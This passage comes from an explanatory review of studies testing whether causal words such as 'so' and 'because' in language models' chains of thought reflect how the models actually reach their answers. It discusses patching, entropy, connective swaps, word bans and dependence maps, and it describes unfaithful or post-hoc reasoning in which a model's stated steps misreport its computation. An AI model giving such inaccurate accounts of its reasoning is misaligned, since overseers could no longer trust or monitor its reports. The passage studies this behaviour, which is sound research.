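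| She breaks rules | she was unable to join the team | she was able to join the team |
| She did not break rules | she was able to join the team | she was unable to join the team |

Llama and Mistral did well without any worked examples, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.80. F1 combines two measures of accuracy, precision and recall, and runs from 0 to 1.

Take the two sentences about John. They are identical up to the connective, and a model's activations at each word depend only on the text so far, so the two runs first differ at "so" and "yet". Suppose the model is reading the "so" sentence and is about to answer "able". The researchers replace its activations at the word "so", in one layer, with those from the word "yet" in the other sentence. They measure the effect as

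effect = (D after the swap − D for "so") / (D for "yet" − D for "so")

where D is the gap between the model's scores for "able" and "unable". An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that the model now scores the two words as it would for the "yet" sentence.

Swaps at the connective could change the answer in Llama's early-to-middle attention layers but not in higher layers, probably because the information had already reached later positions in the text by then. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, replacing the output of a low layer made little difference, and the answer flipped at around layer 15 of 32. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the lower layers register the relation at the connective, the middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence to determine the answer, and the higher layers mostly carry that answer forward.

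A separate test supports the early part of this account. Simple classifiers were trained to predict "able" or "unable" from the activations at the connective, and some were almost perfectly accurate using a single attention head in layer 3. By that point, the model has processed the first clause and the connective, which together are enough to determine the answer.

The task is still narrow, and the test set had only 30 examples, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked. A model could solve it with a simple rule that picks "able" when "so" follows a favourable clause, picks "unable" when "so" follows an unfavourable one, and reverses these choices for "yet". This rule combines the connective with the clause before it, but it doesn't require knowing why breaking rules would keep someone off a team. Some layers also pushed towards "unable" whichever answer was correct.

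Even so, the two patching studies are good evidence that models represent how one clause relates to another and use this to choose what comes next. In both, however, the researchers supplied the connective and did not test why a model writes "so" in its own reasoning. A model could understand "because" and still use it to give an inaccurate account of its own computation.

### How often models write causal connectives

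Early comparisons mostly found that language models used fewer causal connectives than people do in the same kind of text, which suggests that the models had not simply absorbed human habits. *A Novel Corpus of Discourse Structure in Humans and Computers* (Hemmatian, Feucht and colleagues, 2021) compared human writing about marijuana legalisation with text from GPT-3 and from Grover, a news-writing model based on GPT-2. The human documents averaged 3.56 cause-and-effect relations, compared with 1.71 for Grover's and 1.5 for GPT-3's. More than a third of the relations in Grover's documents made no sense.

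In *AI, write an essay for me*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) also found that essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained fewer discourse markers (a broader class of linking words that includes connectives) than essays by students. The students were not native English speakers, and native speakers may use these words differently. Teachers still rated the models' essays higher on every criterion, so a lower count does not mean that readers found the writing poorly connected.

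*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, reports that AI text uses "because" and "since" less often than human text does, and that its discourse markers in general are fewer and more repetitive. One of the studies, however, found heavy use of linking devices. The evidence is lopsided, since 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5 and 40 covered English. The survey also reports that versions of Llama 3 often join clauses with words like "and", while GPT-4o avoids doing so.

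Whether a model appears to use "because" less often than people do can depend on the measure. In Ko and Li's conversations, "because" appeared in 4.2% of people's sentences that had a connective, but in only 1.7% of the conversational GPT-2's. However, about 11% of people's replies contained a connective, compared with 26% of the model's. As a share of all replies, "because" was therefore roughly as common in both, at a little under 0.5%.

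Counting a single word can also miss substitutions. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates conjunctions in scientific writing more with human authors, and notes that language models often simplify them or replace them with more complex connectives. A model that uses "because" less often may therefore be expressing the same relation in another way.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how developers train models after pre-training. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and Markey, 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions depart from the conventions of the genres they write in. In the same study, text from a version of Llama without that training was much closer to human writing, as Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues note in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026). A chatbot's low rate of "because" may therefore reflect the style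 its developers rewarded, which would make it poor evidence of what the model learned from human text.

Nieth and colleagues compared seven open models with people on 67 grammatical features in conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. Every model differed from people in every genre, but which model came closest depended on the genre, not on model size. Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus in academic writing and how-to articles. A result from student essays may therefore not hold for other kinds of writing, especially chains of thought.

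Causal connectives are very common in chains of thought. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) counted 6,407 uses of "so" and 955 of "therefore" in reasoning text for 500 examples, or about 13 and 2 per example. The newspaper articles in the Penn Discourse Treebank contain far fewer, but a fairer comparison would be how often people say "so" when they think aloud about the same problems. Neither comparison can separate the report and habit hypotheses, because both predict a high rate in chains of thought.

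## Does the choice of connective change what the model writes next?

After writing "The cooks used 20 apples", a model might continue with "so", "but" or "and", and the rest of its solution may or may not depend on which word it writes. Counting uses of "so" and "therefore" cannot show whether it does. Researchers have also measured how uncertain models are at such points, swapped one connective for another, and stopped models from using certain words.

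### Uncertainty about the next word

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If a model has written "23 − 20 =" and gives "3" a probability of 0.99 and "4" a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, using natural logarithms. If it has written "The cooks used 20 apples" and gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "but" 0.3 and "and" 0.2, the entropy is 1.03.

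Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the candidate words at a position, so the word "so" can appear where entropy is high in one sentence and where it is low in the next. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the words mean. If the candidates were "so", "thus" and "hence", with the same three probabilities, the entropy would still be 1.03, even though all three express the same relation and only the wording would be uncertain.

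In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, slightly less than a coin toss (0.693). Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "thus", "since" and "because", along with "wait", "however" and "suppose". Word endings and parts of formulas had the lowest. The researchers called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they saw them as points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning.

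The researchers tested this idea by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely token. Lowering the temperature only at uncertain tokens, those above the 0.672 threshold, hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the rest. Raising it at uncertain tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. These results make sense if several continuations are acceptable where the model is uncertain, but only one will finish a word or a formula. However, the test covered all uncertain tokens, not just connectives.

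Reinforcement learning did not move most of the forks. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared the 20% of positions where a 14-billion-parameter model was most uncertain before and after this training, and 87% were the same. A model's uncertainty about whether to write "because" therefore probably comes largely from pre-training on human text. That fits the habit hypothesis, though a model could also have learned in pre-training to use the word accurately.

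### Different directions or different phrasing

Many high-entropy tokens, where the model is uncertain what to write next, may involve only a choice of phrasing. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and treated them as signs of planning. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase. The researchers concluded that most of the others reflected variation in wording.

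Their definition of planning explains part of that low figure. They class "so we add 5 to both sides" as carrying out a step rather than planning, even if replacing "so" with a different word would have changed the answer.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tested directly whether changing a token changes the final answer. They point out that entropy can be high even where the choice is unimportant, as when a model is uncertain between "company" and "company's". Their method takes the most uncertain positions in a finished response, replaces the token at each one with the model's next most likely alternatives, and has the model write several continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a fork only if a large enough share of the continuations reach a different final answer.

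They applied the method to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to judge whether two numbers in Chinese companies' financial documents refer to the same fact. In versions that had learned by reinforcement learning alone, or had seen human explanations only as hints, the common forks included "because", "but" and "if". Another version had first learned to imitate the human explanations, and its common forks were words about the task, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". This version was also the most accurate, at 90.3% compared with 88.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

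Choosing "because" can change what the model writes next, but how often it does depends on how developers trained the model. These results are counts, so a word can rank high partly because the model writes it often.

### Swapping a single connective

Seunghyun Park and Yuanyuan Lei's *Where Reasoning Breaks* (April 2026) focuses on connectives, which it lists in ten classes, including causal, contrast, condition and temporal. The causal examples include "because", "therefore", "thus" and "since", but not "so" on its own, even though "so" is by far the most common causal connective in chains of thought.

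Park and Lei first measured entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, in two small models, Gemma-3-4b and Phi-4-mini, as they solved ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Gemma's entropy was above 1.0 at 41% of connectives and 7% of other tokens. For Phi, the figures were 57% and 23%. Connectives made up 4% of all Gemma's tokens but 23% of the 1% with the highest entropy. For Phi, they made up 7% and 14%. Both models tended to be more uncertain at connectives than at other tokens, but more than three quarters of their most uncertain tokens were not connectives.

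Park and Lei then took solutions in which the model had always chosen its most likely token, replaced one connective in each solution with a random one from the list, and checked whether the final answer was correct. On ZebraLogic, 41.1% of the correct solutions became incorrect and 16.2% of the incorrect ones became correct. These changes partly cancelled out, and overall accuracy fell from 39.7% to 33.2%.

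Park and Lei infer from the difference between 41.1% and 16.2% that many more connectives spoil a correct solution than fix a wrong one. But almost any disturbance would produce such a difference, because a puzzle has one right answer and several wrong ones, and the puzzles the model first got wrong are probably harder.

They repeated the experiment on deduction problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that earlier models found difficult, and added two comparisons. In one, they replaced the connective with another from the same class. In the other, they left the connectives alone and replaced some other high-entropy token with a random one.

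| Problems | Change | Correct solutions that became incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Connective to random connective | 41.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Connective to random connective | 22.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Connective to one of the same class | 21.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Other high-entropy token to random token | 13.0% |

### The position or the meaning?

In Park and Lei's tests, swapping a connective for another of the same class did almost as much harm as a random swap. The gap was 1.1 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 problems, which could easily be chance. Changing the word at that position therefore seems to matter more than which relation the new word expresses. Park and Lei conclude that connectives direct the logic of what follows, but if that were the whole explanation, replacing "but" with "however" should do little harm, since both mark a contrast.

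Even replacing a connective with one that means the same thing can greatly change what the model writes next. For example, "however" usually takes a comma where "but" does not, and this difference slightly shifts the probabilities of all later tokens. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the two versions of the solution then diverge further. In a long chain of deductions, one of these differences may eventually lead to a mistake.

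The classes are also very broad, so connectives in the same class can differ in meaning. "Because" and "therefore" are both causal, "if" and "unless" are both conditions, and "before" and "after" are both temporal. In "The cooks used 20 apples, therefore only 3 remained", changing "therefore" to "because" makes the leftover apples the reason and the cooks' use of the others the result. Some of the 21.7% may come from reversals like this one. Park and Lei combine these reversals with swaps between close synonyms, such as "therefore" and "thus". An experimenter would have to report the two kinds of swap separately to distinguish the effect of position from the effect of meaning.

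The comparison with other high-entropy tokens has a similar problem. A random token in the middle of a sentence is often gibberish, which a model may ignore as an error. A wrong connective usually reads naturally, so the model is more likely to follow it. The gap between 22.8% and 13.0% could therefore reflect the kind of replacement as well as the position. ZebraLogic has no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 41.1% is due to connectives in particular.

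The connective's meaning must still matter to some extent, because models represent the difference between "so" and "yet" and use it to choose later words. Swapping a connective often changes the answer, but the swaps do not show how often the change in the stated relation is the cause.

### Repairs and better choices

Park and Lei's best evidence for meaning comes from the swaps that fixed a wrong answer. They analysed these for Gemma-3-4b on BIG-Bench Hard and found that the most successful changes replaced a causal connective with one from another class:

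| Causal connective replaced by | Incorrect solutions that became correct |
|---|---|
| Instantiation, such as "for example" | 38.6% |
| Analogy, such as "similarly" | 32.9% |
| Condition, such as "unless" | 27.2% |
| Contrast, such as "however" | 26.9% |

Of the repairs that changed the connective's class, 61.0% started from a causal connective. Park and Lei attribute this to the model committing to a conclusion too early. After "therefore", it has to state a result, whether or not it has done enough work to get the result right. "For example" or "unless" prompts it to keep looking.

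The explanation is plausible, but the figures support it less than they seem to. Park and Lei do not give a repair rate for swaps within a class, so there is nothing to compare the 38.6% with. Nor do they give the share of all swaps that started from a causal connective. If that share was also about 61%, those swaps were repaired no more often than others. Ten classes also allow 90 possible changes from one class to another, so the highest few rates would be high partly by chance.

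If the meaning of a connective strongly controls the answer, helping a model choose better connectives should make it more accurate. Park and Lei tested this idea in several ways. One method, called branching, applies when the model's most likely next token is a connective and another connective is among its top 20 candidates. The model writes 20 tokens after each connective, and the method keeps the one whose continuation the model is most confident about. This raised Gemma-3-4b's ZebraLogic score from 38.8% to 42.0% but lowered the larger Gemma-3-12b's from 53.2% to 52.4%.

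Another method trained the models on pairs of connectives, one of which had led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. It raised the larger Gemma model's score to 55.6%, but lowered that of Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 60.8% to 58.4%. Branching raised Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 70.2% to 92.5%, but the model reached 91.3% with beam search, a standard method that explores several continuations at once without treating connectives specially. Choosing a connective carefully can evidently help much less than a bad connective can hurt.

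### Banning words

Other researchers have stopped models from writing certain words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words that often accompany second thoughts, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "maybe". They set the score of each banned token so low that the model would almost never pick it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, did the same with a similar list and a much smaller model. The first three rows of the table come from the first paper, and the last row comes from the second.

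| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with ban | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Average of six mathematics tests | 43.9% | 44.0% | −31% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a change of three points is about one problem. The models wrote much less and did about as well. They also kept checking their work without the usual words for it. In one example, Qwen3-32B normally derived the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still discarded a false solution and verified its answer, but it did each once.

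The ban lowered some other models' scores more. On AIME 2025, the smaller Qwen3 models dropped by more than 12 points. Developers had trained these models by distillation, which means teaching them to imitate a stronger model's reasoning text. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the form of the text they learned from.

Ding and colleagues also used a distilled model, but its average score did not fall. This may be because they cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, compared with 32,768 in the other study, so a ban that shortened the reasoning also saved some answers from being cut off. Their model still lost between one and two points on AIME 2024 and 2025.

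Ding and colleagues also found direct evidence that one word can change what a model writes next. They inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that did not contain the word. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold. This may be how a model gets stuck in a loop of checking, with each "wait" making the next more likely.

Neither list of banned words includes "because", "so" or "therefore". The results show that a model can often perform an operation without using the usual words for it. The same may be true of causal connectives, but these experiments did not test that.

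In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) present evidence that "so" may be harder to replace. At each point in a model's reasoning, they measured how much knowing its internal state reduces uncertainty about the answer (the mutual information between the two), and found that this amount rises sharply at a few points. When they translated the internal states at these peaks into words, they mostly got "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing the model from writing such words hurt its reasoning, while suppressing other words had little effect.

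This conflicts with the small losses in the table. One possible reason is that "so" was on neither of the other lists. Another is the choice of models, since the smaller Qwen3 models also did badly without "wait". The peaks are relevant to the report hypothesis. If a model's state tends to be especially informative about the answer when it is about to write "so", the word may often mark a point where the model has made progress. But a model that settled on its answer in some other way could also write "so" at that point.

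### Deleting tokens by type

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) deleted tokens from finished reasoning one at a time, always choosing the token whose removal left the remaining reasoning and the answer most probable under the model. The tokens that survive longest are the ones that most help the model predict the rest. Singh and Hakkani-Tür then sorted the tokens of 1,000 solutions to school arithmetic problems into six types.

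Numbers and mathematical symbols lasted longest, and pronouns disappeared early. Connectives were split between two groups. "So" was grouped with "first", "now" and "let's", which organise the reasoning, while conjunctions were grouped with articles, prepositions and punctuation. Both groups disappeared at close to the average rate. This suggests connectives are not especially important, although an average over such mixed groups could hide a few words that matter a great deal.

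Singh and Hakkani-Tür delete connectives while Park and Lei replace them, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can still infer how two statements are related when "therefore" is deleted, as readers do when writers leave a causal relation unmarked, but putting "unless" in its place makes the text state the wrong relation. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also score existing text, including all the numbers after the missing word, whereas Park and Lei's models have to write the rest of the solution themselves.

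Singh and Hakkani-Tür caution that their ranking is not a causal explanation of the model's internal computation. The ranking also changes with the measure. When they tried to preserve only the probability of the answer, not that of the reasoning, the differences between the types shrank.

### Causal words and correct answers

If connectives steer a model's reasoning, reasoning with more "because" and "therefore" might be more accurate. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*. They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label teachers' actions, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for reasoning, in transcripts of mathematics lessons and briefly explain each label. They then compared the models' labels with trained educators' labels.

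Explanations of correct labels contained 0.18 causal words per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for incorrect labels (p = 0.015). Explanations of incorrect labels contained more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and more words like "think" and "realize". Contrast words, such as "but", were about equally common in both.

This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the words to see whether accuracy changed. They also describe the explanations as justifications of a label the model had already given. If so, a "because" in the explanation cannot have helped the model choose the label.

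The subject matter is an obvious alternative explanation. "Because" was one of the words most typical of correct labels for "pressing for reasoning", along with "justify" and "explain why". A teacher who asks pupils to justify an answer is easy to recognise as pressing for reasoning, and a model describing that request will tend to use causal words. The clear exchange would then explain both the correct label and the "because".

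The difference is also too small to help with individual answers. Correct explanations contain 0.18 causal words per 100 words, and incorrect ones contain 0.12. If a typical explanation has 20 words, roughly one correct explanation in 28 contains a causal word, compared with one incorrect explanation in 42. The p-value may make the difference look more certain than it is, because the 30,300 explanations are not all independent. They concern only about 10,500 utterances, many of them labelled by more than one model.

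### Steering is not reporting

Swapping connectives tests only whether they influence what the model writes next, not whether they accurately reflect its reasoning. Park and Lei replaced the model's connectives with randomly chosen words, such as "unless" in place of "therefore". Because the new words were random, they could not reflect the model's reasoning, but they still changed many of the answers.

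High entropy at a connective is also a reason to doubt that the connective reports what the model actually used. In the apple example, the model gave "so" a probability of 0.5, "but" 0.3 and "and" 0.2. If the model samples from these probabilities, chance decides which word appears. A reader who sees "so" may think the model has derived what comes next, but the same activations would have produced "but" 30% of the time. If the options had been "so", "thus" and "hence", they would all have meant the same thing to the reader. Park and Lei found that another connective was usually among the top five candidates at uncertain points, but some of these alternatives may have been synonyms.

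When the model could plausibly have written a different connective, the one it writes may indicate what it will do next more than what it has already done. After writing "so", it is likely to state a result, which it may work out only then. In "the cooks used 20 apples, so 3 remained", it might write "so" out of habit and then subtract 20 from 23 to get the 3. The "so" would still be accurate, because the model did use the 20. To test whether the model used the 20, an experimenter would have to keep the "so" and change the 20.

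## Do the links stated between steps match the links the model uses?

A researcher can test a single link by changing the 20 and keeping the "so". Repeating a test like this for every pair of steps in a chain of thought maps the chain's model dependence. A reader can also mark which earlier steps each step follows from, which maps the chain's semantic dependence. If "so" and "therefore" accurately report how the model reached its conclusions, the two maps should largely agree.

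### Rewriting a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) mapped dependence in a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model solved each problem 25% to 75% of the time, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

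To test a sentence, they cut the solution off just before it and had the model write the rest again, 100 times. A new version often starts with a sentence that means much the same as the original, which reveals little about whether the original mattered. They therefore kept only the versions that started with something different, using a separate model to score how similar two sentences are. The influence of the sentence on a later one is

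influence = P(later sentence appears | original kept) − P(later sentence appears | different sentence in its place)

Suppose a model solving the apple problem writes that there are 9 apples in 95% of the versions that keep "only 3 remained" and in 60% of the versions that start with something else. The influence is then 0.35. A negative value would mean that the original sentence made the later one less likely.

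In resampling, the model writes new text in place of the removed sentence, so there is no gap as there is with deletion. But like deletion, resampling can miss a real link if the model works out the removed sentence's result again.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. This is surprising, since a reader would normally trace an answer back through the calculations. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that earlier sentences often determine the calculations. Once the model has chosen a method, it will probably do the same sums however it begins the next sentence. But calculations shifted the model's answers most in a different test, where the researchers interrupted it after each sentence with "Therefore, the final answer is".

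### Hiding a sentence

The researchers also hid sentences from the model without changing the text. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and recomputed the model's probabilities for every later token. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

KL(P ‖ R) = p₁ log(p₁ / r₁) + p₂ log(p₂ / r₂) + …

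It is zero if the two sets are identical and grows the more they differ. The score for a pair of sentences is the average logarithm of this figure over the tokens of the later sentence.

Masking is meant to pick out direct links. If step 4 uses step 3, and step 3 uses step 2, hiding step 2 should make little difference to step 4, because the model can still read the result in step 3. Resampling step 2 would also capture its indirect influence on step 4 through step 3.

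Blocking attention may also put the model in a state unlike any in its training, so Bogdan and colleagues compared the masking scores with resampling scores. The two were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the links. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. The researchers consider these correlations substantial, since resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Even so, the two measures of model dependence often differ on which links are strong, which limits how well either could match the links in the text.

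### Marking the links in the text

Lee and colleagues mapped semantic dependence with a scheme called ReasoningFlow. It divides a chain of thought into steps, usually sentences, and splits a sentence if its parts do different jobs. For example, it splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan. Each step gets one of eight labels: reasoning, planning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example or conclusion.

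The annotator then draws arrows to each step from the earlier steps it needs, and labels each arrow as one of 14 kinds. The table shows four of these kinds, with examples shortened from the annotation guide.

| Kind of link | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| infer | Sulfuric acid is a strong acid, | so it will fully dissociate |
| proceed | I don't see any patterns in the sequence. | Let's assume that the sequence is not periodic. |
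| verify | So, a + b = 7/2. | But let me double-check. |
| negative | H: 2 + 2*2 = 6? | Wait, no. |

Four of the researchers annotated 31 solutions by hand, with two working separately on each. Their agreement was 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the arrows, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that trained readers can mark the links consistently, though all four had helped develop the scheme and worked from the same division into steps.

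Google's Gemini models then annotated 1,260 chains of thought containing 247,700 steps. The chains came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B) and two non-reasoning models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). The tasks were AIME mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA test, and debating topics. Each step had an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming arrows, depending on the model and task, so the text typically presents a step as following from one or two others.

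Gemini's arrows were less reliable than the researchers' own, with an F1 score of 0.65 against the hand annotations. On 30 other chains, where a person corrected Gemini's arrows instead, the score was 0.87, but people correcting a finished annotation tend to accept arrows they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

### Comparing the two maps

Lee and colleagues tested whether masking reveals the same links. For QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, they hid one step at a time, as Bogdan and colleagues had, and scored how much this affected each later step. They then used the highest scores to predict where the arrows were.

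They compared these predictions with a crude rule that ignores the model and links each step to the one, two, three or more steps just before it. The masking scores beat random guessing but were no better than this rule for either model, in mathematics or science. The scores seem to predict arrows mainly because both tend to link nearby steps.

Mistakes in Gemini's annotation explain only some of the mismatch. The researchers checked 30 of the highest masking scores that had no matching arrow. In 7 cases, Gemini had missed an arrow. In the other 23, the text either did not link the two steps or linked them only through other steps.

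This is the most direct evidence against the report hypothesis so far. If a model usually relied on the statement that its "so" points back to, hiding that statement should have a noticeably different effect from hiding the statements around it.

### What happens to wrong steps

The arrows can also show where an error leads. Lee and colleagues had Gemini mark incorrect steps in the mathematics and science chains, then followed the arrows from each one. For the three reasoning models, the errors divided as follows:

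| Where the arrows lead | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Not to the answer | 79.6% |
| To a correct answer | 6.0% |
| To an incorrect answer | 14.4% |

These figures give equal weight to each model on each task. Pooling all 8,134 errors instead gives 83%, 6% and 11%. The share of errors that never reached the answer ranged from 64% for GPT-oss to 89% for DeepSeek-R1, both on AIME. The other two models were less consistent. In mathematics, 63% of Qwen2.5's errors led to a wrong answer, compared with 10% of DeepSeek-V3's. In science, 60% of DeepSeek-V3's errors did.

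Most errors lead to no later step because the model abandons or corrects them. The researchers inspected 30 such errors. Of these, 12 belonged to an approach that the model gave up, 10 were soon corrected, 3 followed from an assumption that the model rejected, and 2 were irrelevant. In the other 3, Gemini had missed an arrow. Gemini's error labels are also imperfect. When people rechecked 153 steps that it had labelled wrong, they judged 61% clearly wrong, 19% somewhat wrong and 20% not wrong.

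The researchers describe the weak connection between errors and answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. But if a model openly drops a mistake and then answers without it, the text may be an accurate record. The 79.6% comes entirely from the arrows in the text, so it doesn't show that the model ignored those steps. A failed attempt can influence which method the model tries next.

The 6.0% is more suspicious, because in these cases the text presents a correct answer as following from a false statement. The model may have reached the answer in some other way or by luck, since a science question offers only a few options and a slightly wrong intermediate value can still point to the right one. The figure is also sensitive to the choice of annotator. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions, the share of errors leading to a correct answer rose from 3.7%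 to 9.2%, and the share leading to an incorrect answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The share that never reached the answer hardly changed.

### How much dependence goes through the stated links?

Masking scores one earlier step at a time. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) instead measures the combined contribution of all earlier steps, then calculates how much of it comes from the steps the text relies on.

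They have a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read a finished solution. For each step, it lists the smallest set of earlier steps that would be enough, along with the problem, to derive that step. These can be called its cited steps, although the text need not name them. The researchers then compute the original model's probabilities for each token x of the step in three contexts:

- **All:** the problem and every earlier step.
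- **Cited:** the problem and only the cited steps.
- **Problem:** the problem with no earlier steps.

In every case, the model also sees the part of the step that comes before x. The contribution of the earlier steps is the change from "problem" to "all", and it splits into two parts:

log [p(x | all) / p(x | problem)] = log [p(x | cited) / p(x | problem)] + log [p(x | all) / p(x | cited)]

This is true for any three probabilities, because p(x | cited) cancels out on the right. The first part is what the cited steps add to the problem, and the second is what the other steps add once the model has the cited ones. Replacing each part with a KL divergence, which covers every token the model could have written, gives the two quantities in the measure:

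D2 = KL(cited ‖ problem)

D1 = KL(all ‖ cited)

unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

The researchers add up D1 and D2 over a step's tokens to score that step, and over all steps and the final answer to score the whole chain. For a single chain, D1 and D2 don't add up exactly to the total contribution, but in theory they do on average over many chains.

### An invented example

Suppose a model writes this solution to the apple problem:

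1. I remember seeing this problem, and the answer was 9.
2. Only 3 apples remained after lunch.
3. The cafeteria then bought 6 more, so it has 9.

Step 3 cites step 2. The table gives three sets of invented probabilities for the "9" in step 3, with all other tokens combined into one alternative.

| What the model relies on | All | Cited | Problem | D1 | D2 | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
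| Mostly step 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.551 | 8.5% |
| Mostly step 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.595 | 0.020 | 96.7% |
| The problem alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.003 | 0% |

The calculation for the first row, with natural logarithms, is

D2 = 0.90 log(0.90 / 0.40) + 0.10 log(0.10 / 0.60) = 0.551

D1 = 0.98 log(0.98 / 0.90) + 0.02 log(0.02 / 0.10) = 0.051

unfaithfulness = 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.551) = 8.5%

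In the second row, step 2 adds little, and the model's confidence is high only when its input also includes the remembered answer from step 1. The "so" in step 3 presents the 9 as following from the 3, but the model mostly got the 9 from step 1. The measure is designed to detect this kind of mismatch.

The score misses the kind shown in the last row. The model has already reached 9 from the problem, so the steps are post-hoc reasoning, yet the score is a perfect 0%. The score is a share of the earlier steps' total contribution, however small, so when D1 and D2 are both tiny, a low score is not evidence that the model needed the cited step.

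### Scores for real solutions

In one solution that Liu and colleagues print, Qwen3-30B finds the area of a circle from its equation. It rearranges the equation, completes the square, finds that the radius is 5, and computes an area of 25π. Each step cites only the one before. For the radius step, D1 is 3.8 and D2 is 25.0, so unfaithfulness is 13%. Unfaithfulness is 6.5% for the area step and 4.7% for the whole solution.

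The table gives Qwen3-30B's average scores on MATH, the harder Omni-MATH-2, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The last two columns are from experiments with hidden hints.

| Test | Part scored | No hint | Answer supplied | Outline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| MATH | Answer only | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
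| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole chain | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer only | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer only | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |

Without hints, unfaithfulness was about 18–26% over whole chains and 3–5% at the answer, so roughly three quarters or more of what the earlier steps contributed came from the cited ones. Unfaithfulness is probably so low at the answer because the answer often just repeats the result of the last step.

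The prompt asked the model for numbered steps, ideally three to ten, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. When the researchers dropped this format on MATH and had another model divide the text into steps afterwards, unfaithfulness rose to 27.8% over the whole chain and 9.2% at the answer. The format may therefore make the text reflect the model's dependencies more accurately than it normally would.

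Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between how unfaithful a solution was and whether it was correct. But unfaithfulness at the answer rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

They also removed every step that the graph did not connect to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and test, and the largest change was a fall of 3.3 points. So the graphs were a good guide to which steps the models could do without, although removing some of the connected steps might also leave an answer unchanged.

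### Checks with hidden hints

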